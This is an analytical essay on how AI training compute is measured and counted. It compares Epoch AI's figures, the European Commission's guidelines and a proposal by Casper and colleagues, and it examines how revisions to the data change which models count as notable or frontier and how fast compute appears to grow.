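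The argument depends on how OpenAI divided its compute between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, pretraining falls to $20 million and post-training stays at $2 million, so post-training rises from 1% to 9% of the total while the total falls by a factor of nine.

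Those amounts are illustrative, not estimates of what OpenAI spent. The saving is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's cost only a little below Grok 4's $500 million. The 9% is also illustrative, and OpenAI may have used a much larger share for GPT-5's reinforcement learning.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A larger model takes longer to run through the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and each attempt to scale up needs experiments and good training material. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. So OpenAI probably pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, which was then unreleased.

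If GPT-5's base model used about as much compute as GPT-4o, GPT-5 probably still ranks below GPT-4.5 in total training compute. To match the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5's reinforcement learning would need 68% as much compute as its base model. To match 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the low end of the hardware-based estimates, it would need about 140%. At 30%, the top of Epoch AI's range for the o-series, GPT-5's total would be 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below both estimates. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute the base model used.

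Broader counting rules could reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments count, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote some of its data. If GPT-4.5 had written some of GPT-5's training text, counting all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5 would automatically rank GPT-5 higher. Epoch AI raises the general possibility but doesn't claim that OpenAI did this.

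### Grok 3 and Grok 4

A company can also release a new product built on an earlier pretraining run. Epoch AI's later figures are 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released five months after Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's chip-hours by scaling up Grok 3's, but did not say whether the result includes Grok 3's run.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. That would be consistent with a fresh run, but also with further pretraining of Grok 3, since the data from both stages would count towards Grok 4's total.

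| | Grok 4's figure includes Grok 3's run | Grok 4 was a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| New compute for Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4's new compute relative to Grok 3 | 0.43x | 1.43x |
| Both models together | 5 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 |

If the two models share a run, adding their rows overstates xAI's compute by 70%. The same goes for electricity and cost, because Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's 310 gigawatt-hours and $490 million from the same chip-hours.

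If Grok 4 shared a run with Grok 3, lowering Grok 3's figure by 25% would also raise Grok 4's new compute fourfold, with no change to Grok 4's own entry. Under the earlier Grok 3 estimate of 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, only 0.36 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's total would be new.

Suppose Grok 4 were the newest of eleven models spaced half a year apart, with training compute growing 5.0x per year. Recording Grok 4's compute as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26 would lower the fitted growth rate to 4.5x per year.

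### Distillation, synthetic data, merged models and failed runs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training, but its own run includes none of the teacher's operations. Two sets of accounting rules written for regulators treat this differently. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the phrase "cumulative amount of computation" in the EU's AI Act, list fewer things to count.

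Casper and colleagues argue that narrow accounting encourages developers to make a project look cheap. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of R1, even though DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling R1.

Links between models have to connect particular saved versions, because two named models can each contribute to the other. An early version of V3 led to a version of R1, whose outputs then helped train the final V3. If the links connected only the names, and each model inherited the other's full compute total, V3's total would have to equal itself plus the new compute in both models, which is impossible.

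Casper and colleagues understood the European Commission's draft to count the compute used to train teacher models. The final text excludes that compute but counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data, including data the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

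Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training the student on it. Suppose a student with 70 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion synthetic tokens. Its training takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose also that the developer's private teacher is the size of Llama 3.1 405B and generated 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept a tenth. Each generated token takes a forward pass of about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating them all took 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

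| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| Plus writing the data, kept or not | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Plus training the teacher | 4.7 × 10^25 |

Casper and colleagues would use the last total, the only one above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule gives the middle total, or the first if the developer publishes the data. Epoch AI's definition of training compute covers base models used as components but has no explicit rule for teacher models or for the compute used to generate data.

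Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model was trained using a teacher model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei in its notes as saying that the model's training did not involve a larger or more expensive model.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that go into the merger, but doesn't explain what to do when the models share a base. If a developer merged the three fine-tunes from the first example, adding their totals would give 3.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the base three times. Counting each run once gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute actually used.

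Failed and exploratory runs are the largest omission. Epoch AI counts only the final run, and the European Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run from ranges for the number of chips, the training time and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so the final run of its largest model accounted for between 3% and 24% of that spending.

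Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches too. They acknowledge that attribution is difficult because a company's basic research may serve many later models. Counting all of that research toward each model would repeat the double counting, and any way of dividing it would be partly arbitrary. They propose that developers file itemized reports that auditors can check.

| Type of compute | Epoch AI | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
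|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's open base model | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
| Training a private teacher model | No explicit rule | Excluded | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | No explicit rule | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Count |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse dangerous requests | Counts | Counts | Excluded |

Casper and colleagues exclude open models from the count because anyone can use them and their records are often unreliable. They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and leave its compute out of the finished model's total.

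### When a modified model gets a new provider

The European Commission counts models differently because it also needs to know who is responsible for each one. It treats everything a company does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If one company made the base model and all three fine-tunes in the first example, the Commission would count them as one model.

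Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guideline threshold for the compute used in the modification is a third of the original model's training compute. For a 10^25 FLOP base model, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a 10^23 FLOP fine-tune falls short by a factor of 33. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models the EU classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to qualify in 2025.

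The one-third rule gives different results from counting only new compute and from including inherited compute. A company that uses 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk model takes on the obligations for such models, although its own compute is well below 10^25. If a company instead adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the modification is only 31% of the original compute, so neither company has a model above 10^25 FLOP to report. This gap can occur for base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

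The AI Act changed in 2026, but the one-third test still seems to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still includes it, with the same fallback thresholds. The amendments described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, which took effect in July 2026, mainly concern deadlines for high-risk systems, watermarking and a ban on certain sexual images. The Mondaq article dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 2025.

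The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### Choosing a total

New-compute counting works well for estimating how many chips, how much electricity or how much money a set of training runs needed. Its figures can be summed without counting any compute twice, though the total misses any experiments the dataset leaves out. It is a bad guide to what a model can do. A 10^23 FLOP fine-tune of a 10^25 FLOP model keeps most of what the base model learned, but it would be listed with the same compute as a model trained from scratch with 10^23 FLOP, which would make it look far weaker than it is.

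Inherited totals are the better choice for studying how performance depends on compute, though reasoning models have weakened the case for them. Epoch AI found that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining uses 100 times as much compute as post-training, as it used to, tripling post-training raises the inherited total by 2%, while tripling pretraining raises it by 198%. Two models with almost the same total can therefore differ greatly in ability, so analysts would do better to keep pretraining and post-training compute in separate columns.

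Inherited totals can also make a trend look more certain than it is. Four rows that share a base model contain little more evidence than one, but a bootstrap that draws rows independently counts them as four observations. Keeping one row per pretraining run, or drawing all rows that share a base model together, would avoid this.

The broad count that Casper and colleagues propose suits regulators worried about evasion and anyone asking how much compute it would take to match a model's abilities without access to its private predecessors. It is unsuitable for a historical dataset because outsiders can seldom calculate it. A forecast about a legal threshold has to use the law's definition, even if the dataset uses a different one.

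A database could support most of these uses by storing each run's new compute and a link to every model that contributed to it. Epoch AI's base-model field accepts only one entry per model, which is enough for an ordinary fine-tune but not for a merger of several models or a student model that had both a base model and a teacher.

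## How do models move between categories after the fact?

Most analyses of training compute use only part of a dataset, such as its notable models or its frontier models. A model can join or leave one of these groups years after its release if its own data, the rule that defines the group, or the data for other models changes. Revisions to other models' data matter only when the group depends on a ranking or an average.

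Inflection-2.5, a language model from March 2024, could move in any of these ways. Its figure equals the EU's 10^25 threshold only because of Epoch AI's assumption about its predecessor, and would be 16% lower without it. The rule has also changed, since Epoch AI cut its frontier category from ten places to five in 2026. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both came out within the month before Inflection-2.5, and the figures that Epoch AI later imputed for them pushed it down two places. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4 Turbo, the last of which Epoch AI puts at 2.2 × 10^25, also have larger figures. That makes at least five earlier models with larger figures, so Inflection-2.5 can't be in the top five for its release date.

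### Notable models

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues required every model to advance the state of the art and meet another criterion, such as having more than 1,000 citations. By early 2024 Epoch AI had loosened this rule, so a model could qualify by meeting any one of four criteria: a state-of-the-art result, more than 1,000 citations, historical relevance or significant use.

Training cost had become a criterion for calling a model notable by October 2024, when Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's documentation set the cost threshold at $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater. It also set the citation threshold at 5,000 and let staff add models at their discretion.

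In November 2026, Epoch AI's FAQ still gave the citation threshold as 1,000. The documentation is more likely to give the working rule, because it has the detailed criteria and a worked example that uses 5,000. It's unclear when the threshold rose, and Epoch AI's changelog had no entry for it as of May 2026.

A model's category can change as its citations accumulate, even if nobody edits its other data. In early 2024 a script updated citation counts every month from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. Suppose a paper from January 2022 gains 400 citations a year and meets no other criterion for notability. It passes 1,000 citations in mid-2024 and joins the notable models under its 2022 date, although an analyst working in 2023 would not have found it there. If Epoch AI then applies the 5,000-citation threshold, the paper drops out until mid-2034.

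Papers take time to gather citations, so the most recent years are always short of models that qualify through them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's data, counted no notable models from academia in 2024. Stanford HAI warned that universities may still have produced some, since highly cited papers may take years to become prominent.

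A model can also gain state-of-the-art status after its release. Epoch AI considers whether the model was the best at the time, which doesn't change, but normally wants evidence from a recognised benchmark. A benchmark can become recognised later, for example by reaching 100 citations. A model that led an obscure benchmark in 2023 could therefore become notable in 2026 because other researchers had started using the benchmark.

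The cost test could remove models because its threshold, 1% of the cost of the most expensive training run to date, rises over time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which puts the threshold at $4.9 million. A $2 million model passes the test until the most expensive run exceeds $200 million. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether "to date" means the date of the model's release or the date of the check, so it's unclear whether the model would then lose its status. One row suggests the release date, because Epoch AI lists training cost among the reasons that Llama 2 70B is notable, although its recorded cost is only $1.1 million. That label could also be left over from before the threshold rose. Llama 2 70B stays notable either way because it qualifies on three other grounds.

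Stanford HAI's counts of notable models from past years have both risen and fallen. The 2025 edition of its AI Index Report used Epoch AI's data as of March 17, 2025, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used the data as of February 12, 2026.

| Release year | Notable models, March 2025 | Notable models, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
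| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |

Stanford HAI says totals may differ between editions because Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models. Additions can explain the increases but not the lower counts for 2016 to 2020. At least 26 models from those years must have lost their notable status, moved to another year or left the data. The new citation threshold may be responsible, since papers of that age have had time to pass 1,000 citations but often not 5,000. It doesn't explain everything, because 2014 and 2015 should also contain such papers, yet their counts each rose by one.

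These changes altered a headline finding. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that releases of notable models had fallen, and suggested reasons such as the growing complexity of the technology. The fall from 2023 to 2024 was 42% on the data it had then, but is only 18% on the later data. The 2026 edition reports another decline, from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025. I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of three, because the count for 2024 rose by 37 in less than a year.

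### Large-scale models in the 2022 sense

For Sevilla and colleagues, a large-scale model was one that used far more compute than its contemporaries. They measured this with a Z-score:

z = (log10(C) − μ) / σ

A model from 2016 or later counted as large-scale if the log10 of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published around the same time.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* first selected the models that seemed to form a separate group on its chart, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. It then set a threshold that would pick out those models automatically. The paper describes the choice of models as "an intuitive decision" justified *post hoc*.

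Sevilla and colleagues' main argument for separating these models was that, from 2016, companies were willing to spend much more on a single system than earlier trends would have predicted. They cited rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Separating these models also made the rest of the data simpler, because the training compute of the remaining models grew at about the same rate before and after 2016. But they conceded that, without inside knowledge of the companies, they couldn't tell whether the expensive projects were different in kind or just continued a trend.

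"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" lists 13 models that could reasonably be classed as large-scale or not, including DALL-E, Megatron-LM and OpenAI Five. It tests how much this matters by lowering the threshold for large-scale models from 0.76 to 0.6 and then to 0.54. The large-scale group grew from 20 models to 26 and then 32, out of 83, while its doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

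So the growth rate doesn't depend much on the borderline models. But the check can't show that there are two groups, because a cutoff on a single population would also produce a high group and a low one. If log compute followed one bell curve, 22% of models would have a z above 0.76, which is close to the 24% of the sample that the 20 large-scale models made up. A distinct group should also have a gap below it, but 12 models fall between 0.54 and 0.76, where a bell curve would put about six. The sample is too small for this to refute the two-group view, but the argument for that view now depends mostly on the spending estimates.

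Whether a model counts as large-scale under this rule also depends on models published after it. Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others published within 1.5 years of it, before or after. (Their table of definitions gives two years instead.) A new model has only earlier neighbours, whose average date is about nine months before its own. As later models come out, that average moves forward to the model's own date. If compute grows by 0.6 OOM per year, this shift raises μ by 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45 OOM. With a σ of 1.5 OOM, the model's z falls by 0.3. A model that started at 1.0 would end at 0.7 and lose its large-scale status without any change to the existing figures or the rule.

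### Frontier models

In May 2024 Epoch AI replaced the Z-score with a ranking that defined a frontier model as one in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI preferred the ranking because it was simpler, matched intuition better and was less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models. Adding fifty small models to the dataset lowers μ and could make a mid-sized model count as large-scale under the 2022 rule, but it doesn't change a top 10 already filled with larger models. The two rules also give different growth rates on the same data, 5.3x and 3.7x per year.

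A ranking limits the influence of an outlier but doesn't remove it. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out in 2017, so AlphaGo Zero stayed near the top of the ranking for years. Epoch AI manually excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its preferred estimate of recent growth, on the grounds that most of their compute went into simulating games. A 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data by the researcher Andrew Lohn was more exposed to outliers because it selected models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute, so an error in one record could change which later models qualified.

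| Date | Source | Citations needed to be notable | Frontier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | Over 1,000 | z of at least 0.76, called "large-scale" |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI, trend analysis | Over 1,000 | Top 10 |
| September 2025 | Epoch AI, data page | Over 1,000 | Top 10 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | Over 1,000 | Top 10 |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI, inclusion criteria | Over 5,000 | Not given |
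| June 2026 | Epoch AI, documentation overview | Not given | Top 10 |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | Over 1,000 | Top 10 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | Over 1,000 | Top 5 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, FAQ | Over 1,000 | Top 5 |

The published frontier rule changed from the top 10 to the top 5 between late July and October 2026. Epoch AI noted in its changelog on May 2, 2025 that it had clarified the frontier criterion, but didn't describe the clarification. The clarification probably didn't change the number of models, since Epoch AI kept publishing the top-10 rule for more than a year afterward.

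Cutting the frontier list from the top 10 models to the top 5 removes the label from every model that ranked sixth to tenth at its release and adds it to none. In November 2026, 138 models in the database had the frontier label. The cutoff affects growth rates less than membership. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in compute growth since 2018 between the top 5, top 10 and top 15.

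### How an old row can demote a newer model

A model is a frontier model if fewer than N models released before it have larger compute figures. Correcting an earlier model's figure can therefore change a later model's status.

Suppose the frontier is the top three and a dataset has six models:

| Model | Release | FLOP | Original rank | C corrected to 2.5 × 10^23 | X added | A corrected to 2.5 × 10^23 |
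|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2020 | 5 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | July 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | October 2020 | 3.5 × 10^23 | – | – | 2 | – |
| C | January 2021 | 1 × 10^23 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | July 2021 | 2 × 10^23 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | January 2022 | 4 × 10^23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F | July 2022 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

At first, every model except F is a frontier model. Then researchers learn that C used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^23. C's rank stays the same, but its figure now exceeds D's, so D falls to fourth and loses its frontier status. Someone who looked only at D's row would find no reason for the change.

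Suppose C's figure had been right, but the maintainers had missed X, a model from October 2020. Adding X later would put it in the frontier and remove both C and D. A downward correction can also promote a model. If a correction in 2026 lowers A's figure to 2.5 × 10^23, F moves up to third and becomes a frontier model four years after its release.

Corrections to release dates can have the same effect. When Epoch AI knows only the year of release, it enters July 1. If a model with a larger compute figure than D had come out in October 2021 but was dated July 1, it would wrongly lower D's rank. Models without a compute figure aren't ranked, so adding a missing figure affects the ranking in the same way as adding a model late.

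Correcting one model's compute figure can change which later models count as frontier models, but only among those whose own figures lie between the old value and the new one. If frontier compute grows 5x per year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months, so new models soon pass any old figure that isn't an extreme outlier. A mistake in a row from 2017 is therefore very unlikely to affect which models from 2026 count as frontier models, but it may well have affected which models from 2018 did.

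### Fixed thresholds

In June 2024, Epoch AI began using "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. This definition is unrelated to the 2022 category of the same name. GPT-3 belongs to both groups, but a model can meet either definition without meeting the other. The trend line for the 2022 group starts at 4 × 10^21 FLOP in 2015, a twenty-fifth of the current threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 is large-scale under the current definition, even though Grok 4 used 2,500 times as much compute a year earlier.

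Under a fixed compute threshold, a model's category depends only on its own compute estimate, so adding or correcting another model's entry can't change it. The category does become less exclusive as more models pass the threshold. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024.

In October 2024, 127 models were confirmed to be over 1e23 FLOP, and another 94 had no confirmed figure but were probably over it. Epoch AI's page describes 221 models as having "known compute", but this total seems to include the unconfirmed ones, since 127 and 94 add up to 221. The database now has a field called "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP", which covered 521 models in November 2026. That count is more comparable to the 221 than to the 127, since it also seems to include unconfirmed models.

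Even when a model has a figure, uncertainty about it can leave the model's status in doubt. Suppose the best estimate is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25, and the 90% interval extends a factor of three either way. If the error is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate, the chance that the model is above the threshold is

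P = Φ(1.645 × log(E / T) / log(k))

E is the estimate, T is the threshold and k is the factor of three. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of its centre, so one standard deviation here is log10(3) / 1.645, or 0.29 OOM. The estimate is 0.176 OOM above the threshold, which is 0.61 standard deviations, so P is about 73%. The model belongs on the list, but there is a 27% chance its true compute was below 10^25.

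Epoch AI's confidence labels correspond to the wider intervals in the table:

| Best estimate (FLOP) | 1.5x either way | 3x ("Confident") | 10x ("Likely") | 31x ("Speculative") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 65% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 95% | 73% | 61% | 58% |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 99% | 81% | 66% | 61% |
| 3.0 × 10^25 | Over 99% | 95% | 78% | 70% |

Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is so close to the 10^25 threshold that even a good estimate can't show which side it falls on. Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25, is much more likely to be above the threshold than the "Confident" column implies, because Nvidia disclosed its parameter and token counts, which makes an error anywhere near threefold unlikely. Gemini 1.5 Pro is more doubtful because its estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 comes from benchmark scores. If the error in that estimate is typical of those in Epoch AI's test of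 the method, and not biased in either direction, the chance that the model passed 10^25 is about 72%.

The total number of models above a threshold can be more reliable than the list of names. Suppose ten models have estimates of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and ten have estimates of 6.7 × 10^24, all with a threefold interval. A simple count puts ten above 10^25. On average, 2.7 models in each group would be on the other side of the threshold, so the expected total is still ten even though about five of the twenty are misclassified. This works only if the errors are independent. If Epoch AI had overestimated all twenty for the same reason, such as assuming too high a utilization, the total would be wrong too.

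## How much have published growth rates moved, and why?

Published estimates of how fast training compute grows have ranged from less than 1.4x per year to more than 11x. Most of that spread comes from analysts choosing different years and models. Where the starting year and type of model have stayed roughly the same, as for notable models since 2010, the estimate has barely changed. It was 4.4x per year in 2022, 4.1x in 2024 and 4.4x in 2025.

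| Date | Source | Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known systems with high compute | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| April 2021 | Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | The largest runs | Under 1.4x | Over 2 years |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 98 notable models | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale models (2022 sense) | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
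| May 2024 | Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | 333 notable models | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | Top 10 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | Mid-2020 to 2024 | Top 10 language models | 5.0x | 5.2 months |
| January 2025 | Epoch AI | Since 2018 | Language models in the top 10 outside China | 4.8x | 5.3 months |
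| September 2025 | Epoch AI | Since 2010 | Notable models | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Top 5 language models | 5x | 5.2 months |

Even the oldest of these figures has changed slightly. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months. OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 without explaining the change, which may only be rounding. The change raises annual growth from 10.8x to 11.5x, which compounds to about 40% more compute after five years.

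### Different years

To find out why OpenAI's rate was so much faster than theirs, Sevilla and colleagues reran their analysis over OpenAI's dates, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. They had 31 models from those years, about twice as many as OpenAI, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. When they extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

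OpenAI's rate is 1.06 orders of magnitude per year, compared with 0.63 for the longer period. Changing the dates accounts for about 80% of that gap, and differences in the models and their compute figures account for the remaining 20% or so.

For December 2017 onwards, the same dataset gives a doubling time of 4.5 months, so compute grew faster within each part of the period than over the whole. The slower overall rate therefore doesn't imply that growth slowed sharply after 2017. The earlier fitted line ends at 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower, so a single line through all the models has to be flatter than either. This drop more likely reflects which models the researchers had recorded than a sudden cut in compute, and some of it may be chance, since the ends of short, noisy trend lines are uncertain.

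Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that OpenAI had mixed large-scale models with the rest. Removing the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time over the period OpenAI analyzed from 3.7 to 4.5 months. However, only seven large-scale models fall within that period, so this is weak evidence for two separate trends.

Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis has a cleaner test of the period, because it fits trends with two different end dates to one version of the database:

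| Models since 2010 | Ending June 2020 | Ending May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | 3.2x (2.7x to 3.8x) | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Top 10 | 6.9x (5.9x to 8.0x) | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |

Adding four more years of releases raised one rate and lowered the other, without any revision to the older rows. Projecting forward from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 at the two earlier rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 at between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which came out that month, is within that range at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

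### Different rules on the same data

Between 2022 and 2024, the published growth rate for the biggest models rose from 2.3x to 5.3x per year. Epoch AI had replaced the Z-score rule, which picks models far above the average for their time, with a running top 10. Applying the old rule to the 2024 data gives 3.7x per year, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 4.0x, which doesn't overlap with the top 10's interval of 4.9x to 5.7x.

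Both fits use the same compute figures, so corrections and late additions can't explain the gap between 3.7x and 5.3x. On a log scale, that gap makes up 43% of the rise from 2.3x to 5.3x. The other 57% comes from a longer period, more models and any corrections. The longer period probably explains much of it, since the 2022 trend started in late 2015 and the 2024 trend started in 2010.

If two trend lines started at the same point in January 2010 and grew at 3.7x and 5.3x per year, the faster one would be about 180 times as high as the slower one by May 2024.

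Epoch AI doesn't say why compute grows faster among the top 10 models. One likely reason is that the top 10 becomes harder to enter as the field grows. Few models in the database date from before 2010, so an early model could make the list without using an exceptional amount of compute. By 2024, a model had to use more compute than hundreds of others. The Z-score rule selects a more constant share of models at each date. Some of the growth in the top 10 may come from stricter selection rather than from developers scaling up faster.

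The exact length of the list makes little difference to the growth rate. Epoch AI repeated the fit for every top N from 5 to 20, and the rates ranged from 5.15x for the top 11 to 5.44x for the top 17. Those fits cover the whole period since 2010, and the result is similar for growth since 2018.

The choice of models matters much more in a small sample. Epoch AI found that the training compute of OpenAI's top models had grown 5.3x per year since 2017, but counting only the five flagship GPT models gives 10.9x. That second estimate is very imprecise, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x.

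### A larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues had compute estimates for 98 models released since 2010, and by May 2024 the database had 333. The estimated growth rate fell from 4.4x to 4.1x, a change well within the uncertainty of either estimate.

The 2022 paper predicted that a larger dataset would show a shorter doubling time for recent years, because new entries would mostly be smaller, less-cited models, whose compute seemed to be growing faster than that of the largest ones. Instead, the doubling time rose slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9 months. The 2024 dataset also covers two more years of releases, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size.

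The older part of the record may have changed more than the two headline rates suggest. In the 2024 data, the training compute of notable models grew 3.2x per year from 2010 to June 2020 and 4.1x per year from 2010 to May 2024. Interpolating gives roughly 3.6x for 2010 to February 2022, but the 2022 data gave 4.4x for the same period. If the interpolation is about right, adding and correcting old models lowered the measured growth rate, and new releases then offset most of the drop. But a fitted rate needn't rise smoothly between two dates. Sevilla and colleagues also removed a few models with unusually low compute, a step that Epoch AI's 2024 article doesn't mention.

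Missing data can also move a rate by a similar amount. Epoch AI measured three causes of compute growth at the frontier since 2018. Chip speed grew by 1.41x per year, the number of chips by 1.69x and training time by 1.53x. The product of these rates is 3.6x. Epoch AI then took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the results. This gave 4.3x, close to the 4.2x it got directly from recorded compute. The product of the separate trends is lower because each trend was fitted to a different set of models.

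### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have influenced these trends more than any other models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built both to play the board game Go and introduced them in 2017. Rahman and colleagues found that they were the first models above 10^23 FLOP and used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next model on a similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020.

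The two systems' effect on a trend depends on where they fall in the period. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's 2018 sample, where a very high point makes the line steeper. In a trend from 2015 or 2016 to 2022, both systems fall in the first half and make the line flatter. They are close to the middle of a trend from 2010 to 2024, and a straight line through the top 10 gives growth of 5.3x per year with or without them.

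Nobody outside DeepMind can calculate AlphaGo Zero's compute precisely. The program learned by playing against itself, and DeepMind didn't report how many machines played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes an average of 211 moves per game and calculates that the smaller of DeepMind's two training runs needed 1,595 machines, with 6,380 TPUs (Google's AI chips) in total.

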